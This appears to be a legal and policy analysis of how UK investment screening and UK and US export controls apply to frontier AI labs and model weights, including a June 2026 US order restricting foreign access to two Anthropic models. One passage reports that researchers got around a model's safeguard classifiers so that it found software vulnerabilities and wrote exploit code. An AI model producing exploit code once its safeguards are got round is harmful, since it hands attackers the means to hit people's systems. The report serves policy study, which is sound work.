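The government cannot call in Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, because its power covers only acquisitions completed on or after 12 November 2020, as the UK government's *Check if an acquisition of an entity or asset outside the UK* explains. If the purchase happened today, it would be an obvious candidate for conditions like IonQ's. In 2014 ministers had a weaker power under the Enterprise Act 2002. It generally applied only if the target had British turnover above £70 million or the merger created or increased a share of at least a quarter of a market. DeepMind was then a research company with few sales.

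The 2026 change of leadership does not give ministers another chance to intervene, because nobody acquired shares in a company or rights over an asset as a result. If Alphabet closed the King's Cross office and offered everyone there a job in Mountain View, that alone would not be a trigger event either.

A legal reorganisation, by contrast, can fall under the National Security and Investment Act. If the only share in DeepMind Technologies Limited moved from Alphabet's British holding company to an American subsidiary, Alphabet would still own the lab, but the government would treat the transfer as an acquisition. BCLP's *BEIS issues anticipated National Security and Investment Act market guidance notes*, a law firm's summary of official guidance, explains that a transfer between two wholly owned subsidiaries can require notice even though the ultimate owner stays the same. PLC Magazine's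 *National security and investment* (2025) gives an example close to DeepMind's position, in which an international group inserts a new holding company above a UK subsidiary that develops an AI tool.

The law's wording leaves some room for argument. Schedule 1 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* treats each company in a group as holding the combined interests of them all, so the American subsidiary counted as already holding 100 per cent of DeepMind before the transfer. Section 10 partly addresses this by treating a company in that position as acquiring an interest when something happens that would otherwise count as an acquisition. Alphabet's lawyers could still argue that the subsidiary's percentage had not increased. Few companies would want to test that argument, because the transfer would be void if they lost.

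In 2025 the government promised to relax this rule so that some internal reorganisations would no longer need notice, but it did not say which, according to the law firm Howard Kennedy's *Reforms to National Security and Investment regime announced*. The March 2026 consultation response covered the definitions of sensitive areas and did not mention reorganisations. In April 2026 the rule still applied to them, and the law firm Cripps reported in *Why that group restructuring might not be as straightforward as you think* that there was no timetable for the change and that it did not expect a blanket exemption. The 2025 announcement concerned the duty to notify, so ministers would presumably keep the power to call in a reorganisation that worried them.

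Alphabet could also leave the companies where they are and transfer the technology. The Ultra PMES order covers two steps in which ESCO's subsidiary would first buy the British company and then take over its assets. The government treated the second step as a separate trigger event, although both companies would by then belong to the same group. If DeepMind Technologies Limited owned a set of algorithms and assigned them to an American affiliate, ministers could make the same argument.

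Ministers would first have to establish that the British company had owned the algorithms. If Google LLC already owns the results of the lab's research, as seems likely, sending a copy to California gives it no new rights, so there is nothing to call in. Patents may be an exception. If GDM Holding LLC, the American company named on many recent applications, got its rights from the British company, each assignment may have been a trigger event, though no one would have had to report it.

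Ministers would also need to show a risk to national security, which is difficult when the technology stays with the same owner and goes to an ally. The best argument is the one behind the Oxford Ionics order, that Britain would lose a leading capability. It worked there because quantum hardware and the people who build it cannot be in two places at once, whereas model weights can be copied. An order could make Alphabet keep a copy and a research team in London, but a copy in California would work just as well. To prevent that copy, ministers would have to learn of the plan and make an interim order before anyone sent the file.

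Ministers might not want to stop a lab's technology leaving the country. The government cleared 95.6 per cent of the notifications it reviewed in its latest reporting year without further action, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). Baker McKenzie report that the AI sector's share of call-in notices fell from 21 to 7 per cent in a year, while data infrastructure's share rose from 11 to 30 per cent. These figures reflect which deals companies made as well as what worried ministers. Policy may also be changing. *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a September 2026 commentary from the defence think tank RUSI, describes uncertainty about which capabilities Andy Burnham's "sovereignty-minded" government will decide that Britain must control.

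### Export licensing

Export controls apply to movement across the border, regardless of ownership. The Export Control Order 2008 and rules retained from EU law require a licence to send listed items out of the UK. The Export Control Joint Unit, in the Department for Business and Trade, handles applications, and HM Revenue and Customs investigates breaches. Someone who knowingly evades the controls can go to prison for up to ten years.

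The controls cover electronic transfers of software and technology. Emailing a controlled design to a colleague in another country is an export, and so is putting it on a shared drive for the colleague to open. Reading the important part of a controlled document aloud over the telephone counts too. The controls apply even when the sender and recipient work for the same company.

Britain has no general equivalent of the American deemed export rule. If a Chinese researcher opens a controlled file in King's Cross, the technology has not left the country, so no export licence is needed. The main exception applies when someone passes on technology within Britain knowing that the recipient intends it for weapons of mass destruction abroad.

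The list has two main parts, one for military items and one for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Most of the dual-use entries come from international agreements, chiefly the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls. No entry appears to cover the weights of general-purpose AI models. In April 2024 Britain added several emerging technologies of its own, including quantum computers, some semiconductor technology and advanced 3D printing equipment, but it did not add AI models.

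Some specialised models could fall under existing entries. The military list covers software specially designed for military use, which might include a model trained to steer an armed drone. A dual-use entry covers software specially designed to create or control tools for breaking into computers, and a model built for that purpose might qualify. Gemini can write code for many purposes, including hacking, but Google did not specially design it for any of them. The dual-use controls also exempt most technology and software that is already public, such as the code for AlphaFold 2.

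Under "end-use" controls, officials can require a licence for an unlisted item because of how someone may use it. A company needs a licence if the Export Control Joint Unit tells it that an export is or may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles to deliver them. An exporter that knows or suspects such a use must apply without waiting to be told.

A second end-use control applies to military use in countries under an arms embargo, which for this purpose include China and Russia. In 2022 the government widened it to cover use by police and security forces. Officials could use it to stop a London lab from sending an unlisted model to a Chinese military institute.

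Officials can use this power quickly because they can write to one company about one shipment and need no new legislation. But they must connect the export to a weapons programme or to a military, police or security user in one of the listed countries. They cannot use the power just to keep a valuable industry in Britain.

### Two transfers from London

Suppose researchers in King's Cross have trained an unreleased, general-purpose model at Google's data centre in Waltham Cross, and Google LLC owns the weights. Google wants to send one copy to California and another to Bangalore, where engineers at its Indian subsidiary will train the model further.

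| | London to California | London to Bangalore |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone gain control of an asset? | No, because Google LLC already owns it | Possibly, if the Indian company receives its own right to use the weights |
| Must Google notify ministers? | No | No |
| Does the file need an export licence because of what it is? | No | No |
| Could officials require one because of its use? | Only for weapons of mass destruction | For weapons of mass destruction, or if the file is going on to a military user in an embargoed country |
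| What if Britain added weights to the list? | A general licence would probably cover it | Google would probably need an individual licence |

The transfer to California is the simplest case. Google LLC gains no new rights, and the recipient is a commercial company in an allied country. Even if ministers added model weights to the control list, which they could do by secondary legislation, the weights could probably still be sent there. Britain has a standing general licence that lets registered exporters send most dual-use items to the United States and a few other close partners without applying each time. To stop a model from going to its own developer's headquarters, ministers would have to exclude weights from any such licence and explain the exclusion to the US government.

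Whether ministers could intervene over Bangalore depends partly on the contract between the Google companies. If the Indian engineers work on the model as a service for Google LLC, as DeepMind's British company does, their employer may acquire no right of its own. If Google LLC grants the Indian company a licence to use the weights, that grant could be a trigger event, because the model is an asset in use in London. Ministers could call in the grant, and would then need evidence of a risk, perhaps that security in the Bangalore office was poor or that a hostile state had recruited someone there.

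Export officials would also examine the Bangalore office more closely. India has nuclear weapons and has not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so officials could conceivably issue an end-use notice if one of the engineers had links to a missile laboratory. India is not under a British arms embargo, so ordinary military use there would not be enough to justify a notice. That would change if officials learned that the Bangalore office planned to pass the model to a Chinese military institute.

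Google could avoid most of these questions by training the model in Iowa. Engineers in Bangalore would then download it from the United States, and nothing would leave Britain, even if researchers in London had done all the research. American export rules would apply instead. For a few months in 2025, those rules included a licence requirement specifically for model weights.

### When nothing is sold or moved

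If a lab's model weights stay in Britain and nobody new acquires rights to them, there is no deal for ministers to call in or export for officials to license. A lab could let every employee copy its best model onto a laptop kept in Britain without breaching investment-screening or export-control law.

The government's powers to gather information do not fill this gap. Ministers can demand documents and summon witnesses under the National Security and Investment Act, but only to carry out their functions under the Act, so they could not use these powers to audit the security of a lab that was not involved in a deal. Export officials inspect companies that hold licences, mainly to check that they have kept to the terms. A lab whose work is not on the export control lists does not need a licence, so officials will not normally inspect it.

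What Britain can require of a company therefore depends heavily on when it was bought. The government has a chief security officer of its choosing at Ultra PMES's business because an American company bought it in 2025, but it has no such officer at DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. If Google bought another small AI company in London now, ministers could make vetted directors and strict access rules a condition of the sale, provided they found a risk in the deal that justified them. Those conditions would protect the new company's technology, but Google would still decide how to guard Gemini.

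## The US licence requirement for model weights, 2025 to 2026

On 15 January 2025, five days before Donald Trump returned to office, the US government published the AI Diffusion Rule, the only American rule that has listed AI model weights as a controlled export. It required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models abroad, even to Britain. An exception let American-owned labs share weights with their London offices without a licence if they stored the files under strict security conditions.

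No company ever had to comply with the licence requirement. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it deleted the entry for weights on 19 November 2026.

### What the rule controlled

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) covers the advanced chips used to train AI models and the weights that training produces. BIS had restricted exports of such chips to China since 2022. It added weights because a hostile state that obtained a finished model would not need thousands of chips to train its own.

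The US added entry 4E091 to its control list. It covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations, such as multiplications or additions.

BIS illustrated how to count training operations with a very simple model. For each piece of training data, the computer performs about two operations per weight to produce an output, then four more per weight to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of pieces of data. A model with 1 trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion word fragments, takes 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the 10^26 threshold. The total includes fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose, but not data collection.

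The entry left out open models, whose developers have published the weights. BIS judged that the benefits of open models, for small companies and safety researchers among others, outweighed their risks for the time being. It also knew of no open model that had reached 10^26 operations. People could fine-tune an open model and keep the result private without bringing it under control, as long as they added no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the training needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. (The introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.)

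BIS also meant to exempt closed models that were no better than the best open one, since there would be no reason to steal them. The test was again based on the number of training operations. A closed model was outside the entry if it was trained with fewer operations than a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks. The threshold could therefore rise above 10^26 operations as open models improved, and a Chinese company could have raised it by publishing a stronger open model.

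### Licences and the exception for allied companies

A company needed a licence to export controlled weights to any country, reexport them, or transfer them to a new user within a foreign country. BIS would normally refuse a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside 19 listed places. These included the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and 11 other European countries, but not Switzerland, Poland, India or Israel.

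Companies from the listed places could use a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, which required no application for weights. The recipient could be anywhere except Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia. The recipient had to store the weights in a building that met BIS's security conditions.

The exception depended more on where a company was headquartered than on where it operated. Google's Zurich office could have received Gemini's weights under the exception, even though Switzerland was not on the list. Although Britain was on the list, a London lab with an Indian parent company could not have used the exception.

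The rule also waived the licence requirement for deemed exports and deemed reexports to permanent employees of companies based in the 19 places, whatever the employees' citizenship. A Chinese researcher on Google's permanent staff in London could have opened the weights without a licence under this rule, though a visiting academic might not have qualified. Separate controls on Iran, Syria and North Korea had no such waiver.

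BIS placed no new restrictions on using a model over a network, so ordinary customers would have noticed no change. It wanted people abroad to benefit from American models while the weights stayed in secure places.

### Security conditions on storage

The exception's conditions came from guidelines that BIS had written for large data centres. They would have taken effect on 15 January 2026, a year after the rest of the rule appeared.

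A facility holding controlled weights had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for cloud companies handling its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.

The lab had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used. It also had to review every interface that gave access to them and limit how much data could flow out. If someone could extract the whole model through an interface in six months or less, the lab had to restrict that interface to specific functions, such as querying or fine-tuning the model.

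That limit is strict. A model with 1 trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes, which would take six months to transfer at roughly 130 kilobytes a second. An ordinary office network is about a thousand times faster. A London researcher studying a model's inner workings would probably have had to use an approved tool instead of a personal copy of the file.

Staff also needed vetting. No one who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an arms-embargoed country could have unescorted access to the data centre. Former employees of companies based in those countries needed extra checks. The lab also had to run a programme to detect insider threats.

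British law imposes nothing comparable on a research office. In its introduction to the rule, BIS describes the storage conditions as a safeguard for places with a heightened risk of diversion. London hardly fits that description, but the exception applied the conditions everywhere outside the United States.

### Three cases in London

Suppose an American-owned lab with a London office has a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Suppose too that the exclusion for models no better than open ones does not apply, and that BIS is enforcing the whole rule, including the storage conditions.

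| What the lab does | Does the rule apply? | Does the exception cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the weights from a US server to London | Yes, the copy is an export | Yes, if the London site meets the storage conditions |
| Trains the model in Britain on US-controlled chips | Yes, but the lab needs no licence until the weights move or change hands | Yes, for transfers to the group's offices outside arms-embargoed countries, on the same conditions |
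| Fine-tunes a US model in London | Yes, both to the copy sent to London and to the new version | Yes, on the same conditions |

The lab could use the licence exception to copy the model weights from a US server to a compliant data centre near London whenever it chose, because its ultimate parent is American. The exception did not cover copying them to a researcher's laptop or an ordinary office server room. For that the lab would need a licence, which BIS said it would normally grant for destinations on the list.

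The lab could also leave the weights in Iowa and let London staff use them remotely. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS had long treated the remote use of software on an American server as no export, provided that users could not download the software or receive its code or any controlled technology. On that view, a researcher in King's Cross could send the model questions or start a fine-tuning run in Iowa without triggering the rule. The exemption would not cover opening the file and reading the weights, because the weights were themselves the controlled technology.

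Weights trained in Britain had never been in the United States, so BIS needed another ground for authority over them and wrote a new foreign direct product rule. The rule treated a data centre as a plant, the chips as major components of the plant, and the weights as its product. If the chips were subject to US export rules and on the control list, so were the weights.

The control covered nearly all chips suitable for training a model of this size, including Nvidia's. Google's recent TPUs, which it designs for its own data centres, were also powerful enough to be covered. The control applied whether or not a company was American-owned, so if a British company had trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips in Britain, the weights would have been subject to American law.

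The London lab needed no licence to train the model or to keep the weights where they were. Sending the weights to a Google office in Bangalore was a reexport, although the exception could cover it, while sending them to California was not. To supply the weights to a drug company based in Switzerland, the lab would need a licence that BIS would normally refuse, but it would not need one to let the company use the model over a network.

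A lab that fine-tunes an American model on British machines must first bring the weights to Britain, which is the export in the first row. The fine-tuned version stays above the threshold however little work the London team does, because the count includes the original training. If the team adds 10^24 operations to a model trained with 2 × 10^26, the total becomes 2.01 × 10^26.

The lab could not avoid the licence requirement by using weaker chips for the fine-tuning. BIS said expressly that models trained abroad stayed controlled whatever equipment was used to train them further. If the London team had instead started with an open model and added the same 10^24 operations, it could have sent the result to the Swiss company without a licence under this rule.

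In all three cases the lab could have continued sharing its model between London and California. The rule would have changed where it stored the weights and which outsiders it could give them to.

### Non-enforcement and removal

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. BIS said it would not enforce the rule in the meantime. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, recounts that industry and allied governments had protested about the rule's effects.

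Because a press release does not repeal a regulation, entry 4E091 stayed in the published rules for another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring the entry. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the head of GAO to determine whether the press release was itself a rule, in which case Commerce might have had to submit it to Congress.

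BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's published agenda had said the rule would rescind parts of the 2025 rule and create a simpler framework for exporting American AI.

The licence requirement for model weights formally ended with a rule mainly about chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. It rescinds the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS says "has never been enforced". BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention model weights.

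Morrison Foerster point out that two parts of the 2025 rule survived, both concerning chips. One is a licence exception for companies that develop, make or store advanced chips. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips, which makes an advanced chip made in Taiwan with American technology subject to US law wherever it goes, including to a British data centre. BIS therefore still has authority over the chips at a site like Waltham Cross, but it can no longer claim authority over model weights simply because those chips produced them.

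The November rule also added a control that could affect British data centres. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it knows the site will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The threshold is the processing power of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A data centre that served such customers before the rule has 90 days to obtain a licence.

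Neither the United States nor the UK now includes the weights of general-purpose models on its export control list, so a lab doesn't need a licence to send them from the United States to London simply because they are model weights. Weights in the United States are still subject to the general export rules, including those on embargoed countries and on weapons and military uses. BIS can also write to a single company and require a licence for particular transactions, a power covered in the next section.

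### The compute threshold

BIS chose the number of training operations because it needed a simple measure of a model's capability. It acknowledged that this number was a proxy, and that more computation goes with better performance when the architecture stays the same. In January 2025 its experts expected models trained with 10^26 operations to make attacks that threatened national security significantly easier. Models trained with fewer operations were already in data centres around the world, and foreign developers had comparable ones.

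The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that secret advances in algorithms had let developers of closed models build more capable models with the same computation. A developer with good enough methods could therefore build a leading model without crossing the computation threshold for the licence requirement.

If such a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations, by a simple count it could have sent the weights to London, Zurich or Bangalore without a licence under 4E091, while a less capable model trained less efficiently needed one.

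BIS's method of counting could have brought some of these efficient models back under the licence requirement. Developers often train new models partly on text generated by older ones. If more than a tenth of a new model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, BIS added the operations used to generate that data to the new model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, BIS added the operations used to train that model as well.

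Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and a fifth of that work uses text generated by an older, unpublished model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. The new model would count as at least 1.4 × 10^26 operations and need a licence. Whether a real model crossed the threshold in this way would depend on how its developer made the training data, which outsiders would struggle to check.

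A lower threshold would not have solved the problem, because the exclusion for weaker closed models also relied on the number of training operations. It covered any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model using published methods. A lab with better, secret methods could stay below that number and still build a model that beat every open one. The licence requirement would then not have applied to a model that was worth stealing.

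A threshold based on tests of what a model can do would be more accurate than one based on computation, but harder to plan around. Developers decide how much computation to use before they start training, so they can tell in advance whether a model will need a licence. They learn its abilities only afterwards, and officials would have to keep deciding which tests mattered. BIS said in 2025 that it would consider better measures as they became available.

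### Arguments for and against listing weights

BIS's main argument for a control was that a leak of weights, unlike the theft of a chip, is permanent and can spread without limit. Chip controls lose much of their value if a country that cannot buy enough chips to train an advanced model can obtain the finished model instead.

This argument is sound but limited, because a licence requirement mainly affects people who ask permission. It would not stop a spy from copying weights from a London server. Developers already had strong commercial reasons to guard their best models, and BIS assessed that they kept them closely. The requirement would have stopped a lab from selling weights to a careless customer abroad, which was a real risk but a smaller one than theft.

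The storage conditions are a better reason to list weights, because they would have made theft harder. They would have set a minimum standard of security, with annual outside checks, for developers that might otherwise spend too little on it. For London, they would have been the first legal duty to protect weights as such. The terms would also have been public, so every company could have read them before it built anything, unlike the terms of a private letter to one company.

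The exception's conditions applied only to exported weights, so a lab could avoid them by keeping its weights in the United States. The exception would have required a windowless server room in London but set no standard for storing the same file in Iowa. If the aim is to stop theft, a general security duty on developers would be more direct.

Open models limit what any such control can achieve. A state that cannot obtain the best closed model can download the best open one, so the control denies it only the difference in capability between the two. If open models are a few months behind, a licence requirement delays that state by a few months. That delay might still be worthwhile if the newest models are much better at, say, finding flaws in software, but the case for the requirement depends on a gap that the US government does not control.

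The control also let customers abroad use the models over a network, so a rival could train its own model on the answers. BIS required interfaces to be secure against attempts to extract a model only at sites that relied on the exception and at data centres whose owners it had approved in advance to receive advanced chips.

Allied governments had reason to object to the US claim over weights trained on their own territory. Under the 2025 rule, a British company with British staff would have needed a US licence or an exception to send its own model to a customer in France. Britain was on the list of favoured countries, so the exception would usually have applied, but BIS could have changed the list or the conditions at any time without Britain's agreement.

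Removing the entry spared British companies that dependence but also ended the only published security standard that would have bound an American lab's London office. The US government kept the power to restrict particular models. Within 13 months of announcing that it would not enforce the general rule, it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models.

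## The June 2026 US order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide that night. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

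The order covered British staff at Anthropic's London office as well as customers. Lawyers have argued mostly about the customers, but the government has a stronger legal case for barring researchers who handle a model's weights. A similar letter to Google could cut Google DeepMind's London researchers off from a model they helped to build.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The public version, Fable 5, came with smaller AI systems that check conversations and block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

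No US law required Anthropic to seek approval first. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show officials a new model up to 30 days before release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and Britain's AISI were among those that tested Fable's safeguards before launch.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later tested weaker models, including some from other companies, and found they could do the same.

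The administration took a more serious view. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. An unnamed official gave a similar account in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

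Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. that Friday in Washington (10:21 p.m. in London). Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had to apply for a licence before any export, reexport or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

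Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

### Britain's request for an exemption

The British government spent the following weekend asking the White House to restore British access. An anonymous source close to President Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The remark was not a formal reply, but no British exemption followed. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that US officials expected any relaxation to apply to all countries, as it eventually did.

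The Next Web reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers lost tools they had built around Fable 5. The model had been public for only three days, so they cannot have depended on it for long. The greater concern in London was the precedent. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* observed that users in allied countries could lose a leading model overnight if the United States wished.

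### The letters of 26 and 30 June

Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes its main provision, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to "Anthropic's foreign national employees". The annex named more than 100 companies and agencies, all of them American according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

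The second letter did not mention Fable 5, so the licence requirement for that model remained. For four days, Anthropic's British staff could legally use the version with fewer safeguards but not the one designed for the public. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

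On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying that BIS had evaluated the risk that the models would now reach the wrong hands. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised US officials earlier access to powerful models, quick warnings about serious flaws and computing power for their own research.

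Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners outside the United States, but it was still discussing the timing with the US government. The government therefore kept some influence over who received the model after giving up its legal means of control.

### What the order meant for Anthropic's London office

Anthropic confirmed in its 12 June statement that the order applied to its own foreign employees, inside and outside the United States. The licence requirement also covered every destination, so it applied to London both as a foreign location and as the workplace of many foreign nationals.

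The effect on daily work there has to be inferred, because Anthropic's statements describe how it cut off customers but not what it did with its internal systems. It very probably blocked its British staff too, because letting them continue would have risked prosecution. Any London researchers who worked on Fable's safeguards would then have been unable to test the model while colleagues in California repaired it. Rozenshtein warned more generally that the order could exclude foreign staff who were among the people best able to fix the flaw.

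The table shows how the wording of the letters applies to different people if using a model over a network counts as receiving it. The government took the position that it does, and this is the main point in dispute.

| Who wants to use the models | From 12 June | From 26 June |
|---|---|---|
| British employee in London | Licence needed for both | Licence needed for Fable 5 only |
| American employee in London | Licence apparently needed for both, because London is a foreign destination | Fable 5 still needs one; Mythos 5 is unclear |
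| British employee visiting San Francisco | Licence needed for both | Licence needed for Fable 5 only |
| American employee in San Francisco | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| AISI tester in London | Licence needed for both | Licence needed for both |

The second letter exempted Anthropic's "foreign national employees". Read literally, this left out Americans, so Anthropic still needed a licence to send Mythos 5 to an American employee in London. Commerce almost certainly did not mean to treat Americans there worse than their British colleagues. A few more words would have avoided the problem, but no one outside the government and the company had a chance to comment on the letter beforehand.

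### Is-informed letters and the two powers cited

BIS usually changes export rules by publishing a regulation, but it can also send one company an is-informed letter, which requires a licence for particular transactions with immediate effect. The letters are confidential unless leaked. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used them fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, sometimes before publishing a wider rule.

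Those letters dealt with sales to particular customers or countries. Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic applied worldwide, and he cited two legal powers to justify it.

The first is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The Act also provides for government departments to identify such technologies together, with public comment.

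In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the required process before restricting the models and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it.

The second power, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR when there is an unacceptable risk that a military intelligence service in certain countries will obtain or use the item. These countries include China, Russia and Venezuela, but not Britain.

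A worldwide requirement is hard to fit within that provision. The best defence of the requirement is that a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account from London under a false name, and Anthropic could not tell who its users were. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for its concern. But the firm found no precedent for using these grounds to control access by every foreign person in every country.

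The defence is even weaker for employees. Anthropic knows who its London researchers are and can check their backgrounds, so it does not face the uncertainty that might justify treating every foreign customer as a risk. BIS could have named the staff it distrusted, or required a licence only for staff with ties to the listed countries.

### Whether a model is "technology"

The EAR cover physical goods, software and technology. The Export Control Reform Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, such as the drawings a factory needs to make a missile part. A model does not obviously fit this definition. Mayer Brown point out that Lutnick's letter did not identify which other items Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were necessary for.

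The weights are easier to classify than the running model because they are information, and nobody can run the model without them. BIS had treated weights as technology in control entry 4E091, but it never enforced that entry, and Lutnick did not rely on it.

Commerce could also treat a model as software. That would let it control a copy sent to London without having to explain what the recipient learns from it. It would help less with foreign nationals in California, because the deemed export rule covers source code, the instructions that programmers write, but not object code, the version that a computer runs.

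Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that the model's answers are technology under the EAR. If Fable 5 explained how to build a hacking tool covered by the EAR, the explanation might be information necessary to develop that tool. The user would plainly receive each such answer, so Commerce would not have to show that the user had received the model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular answers. Most answers have nothing to do with weapons or hacking, and those that Commerce feared did not yet exist. Under a much narrower rule against certain answers, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 available in Britain as long as it blocked them, which its safeguards already tried to do.

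### Whether using a model is an export

Suppose a customer in Leeds asks Fable 5 to check some code. She receives an answer but not the model's weights. This counts as an export of the model only if Anthropic has in some sense sent or released the model to her.

BIS's guidance suggests that it did not. BIS has long held that using software remotely is not an export, a view based on advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Businesses have relied on those opinions since, and Mayer Brown found them still on the BIS website after Lutnick's letter. The Harvard essay also cites BIS's 2016 statement that potential access is not a release.

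Commerce's most promising reply is that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining the weights, through distillation. In distillation, a developer asks a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. If answers can transfer a model's abilities, it seems artificial to say that a user receives none of the technology.

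The Harvard essay answers with the example of object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from object code, but the EAR do not treat showing someone object code as a release of the source. Distillation takes similar effort, and ordinary customers do not attempt it. The argument from distillation could justify a control on users who send suspicious numbers of questions, but it does not show that the customer in Leeds received an export when she had her code checked.

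Commerce would face another difficulty if it won this argument. The EAR do not apply to software that its owner has published. If giving someone access to Fable 5 amounts to releasing the model, Anthropic had released it to hundreds of millions of people, which looks much like publication. Commerce could answer that software is published only if recipients are free to pass it on, and that Anthropic's customers had no copy to pass on. But if they had no copy, it is also hard to call their use an export.

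### Staff who handle the weights

An employee who opens, copies or studies the file of weights has received the numbers that make the model work. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, and the Harvard essay accepts that giving someone access to them is probably a release. Downloading them from Iowa to London is also an export in the ordinary sense.

Lutnick's order therefore had a stronger legal basis against some of Anthropic's own researchers than against the public. A London employee who only sends the model questions through an internal tool is in much the same position as the customer in Leeds, but a colleague who retrains the model may need to load the weights.

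Even for staff who handle model weights, the government would have to show that one of the two powers it cited applied. Section 744.22 requires a risk involving a military intelligence service, and a researcher's British passport is not evidence of such a risk.

Rozenshtein seems more favourable to the government than the other two analyses. He calls the legal authority plausible, while the Harvard essay calls it "novel and uncertain" and Mayer Brown stress how far it departs from past practice. The difference is partly due to timing, because Rozenshtein published on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to infer which powers Lutnick had used. Like the others, he doubted that remote use was an export. All three analyses support the view that export law can probably control a file of weights but probably not a conversation with the model.

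### The government's defence

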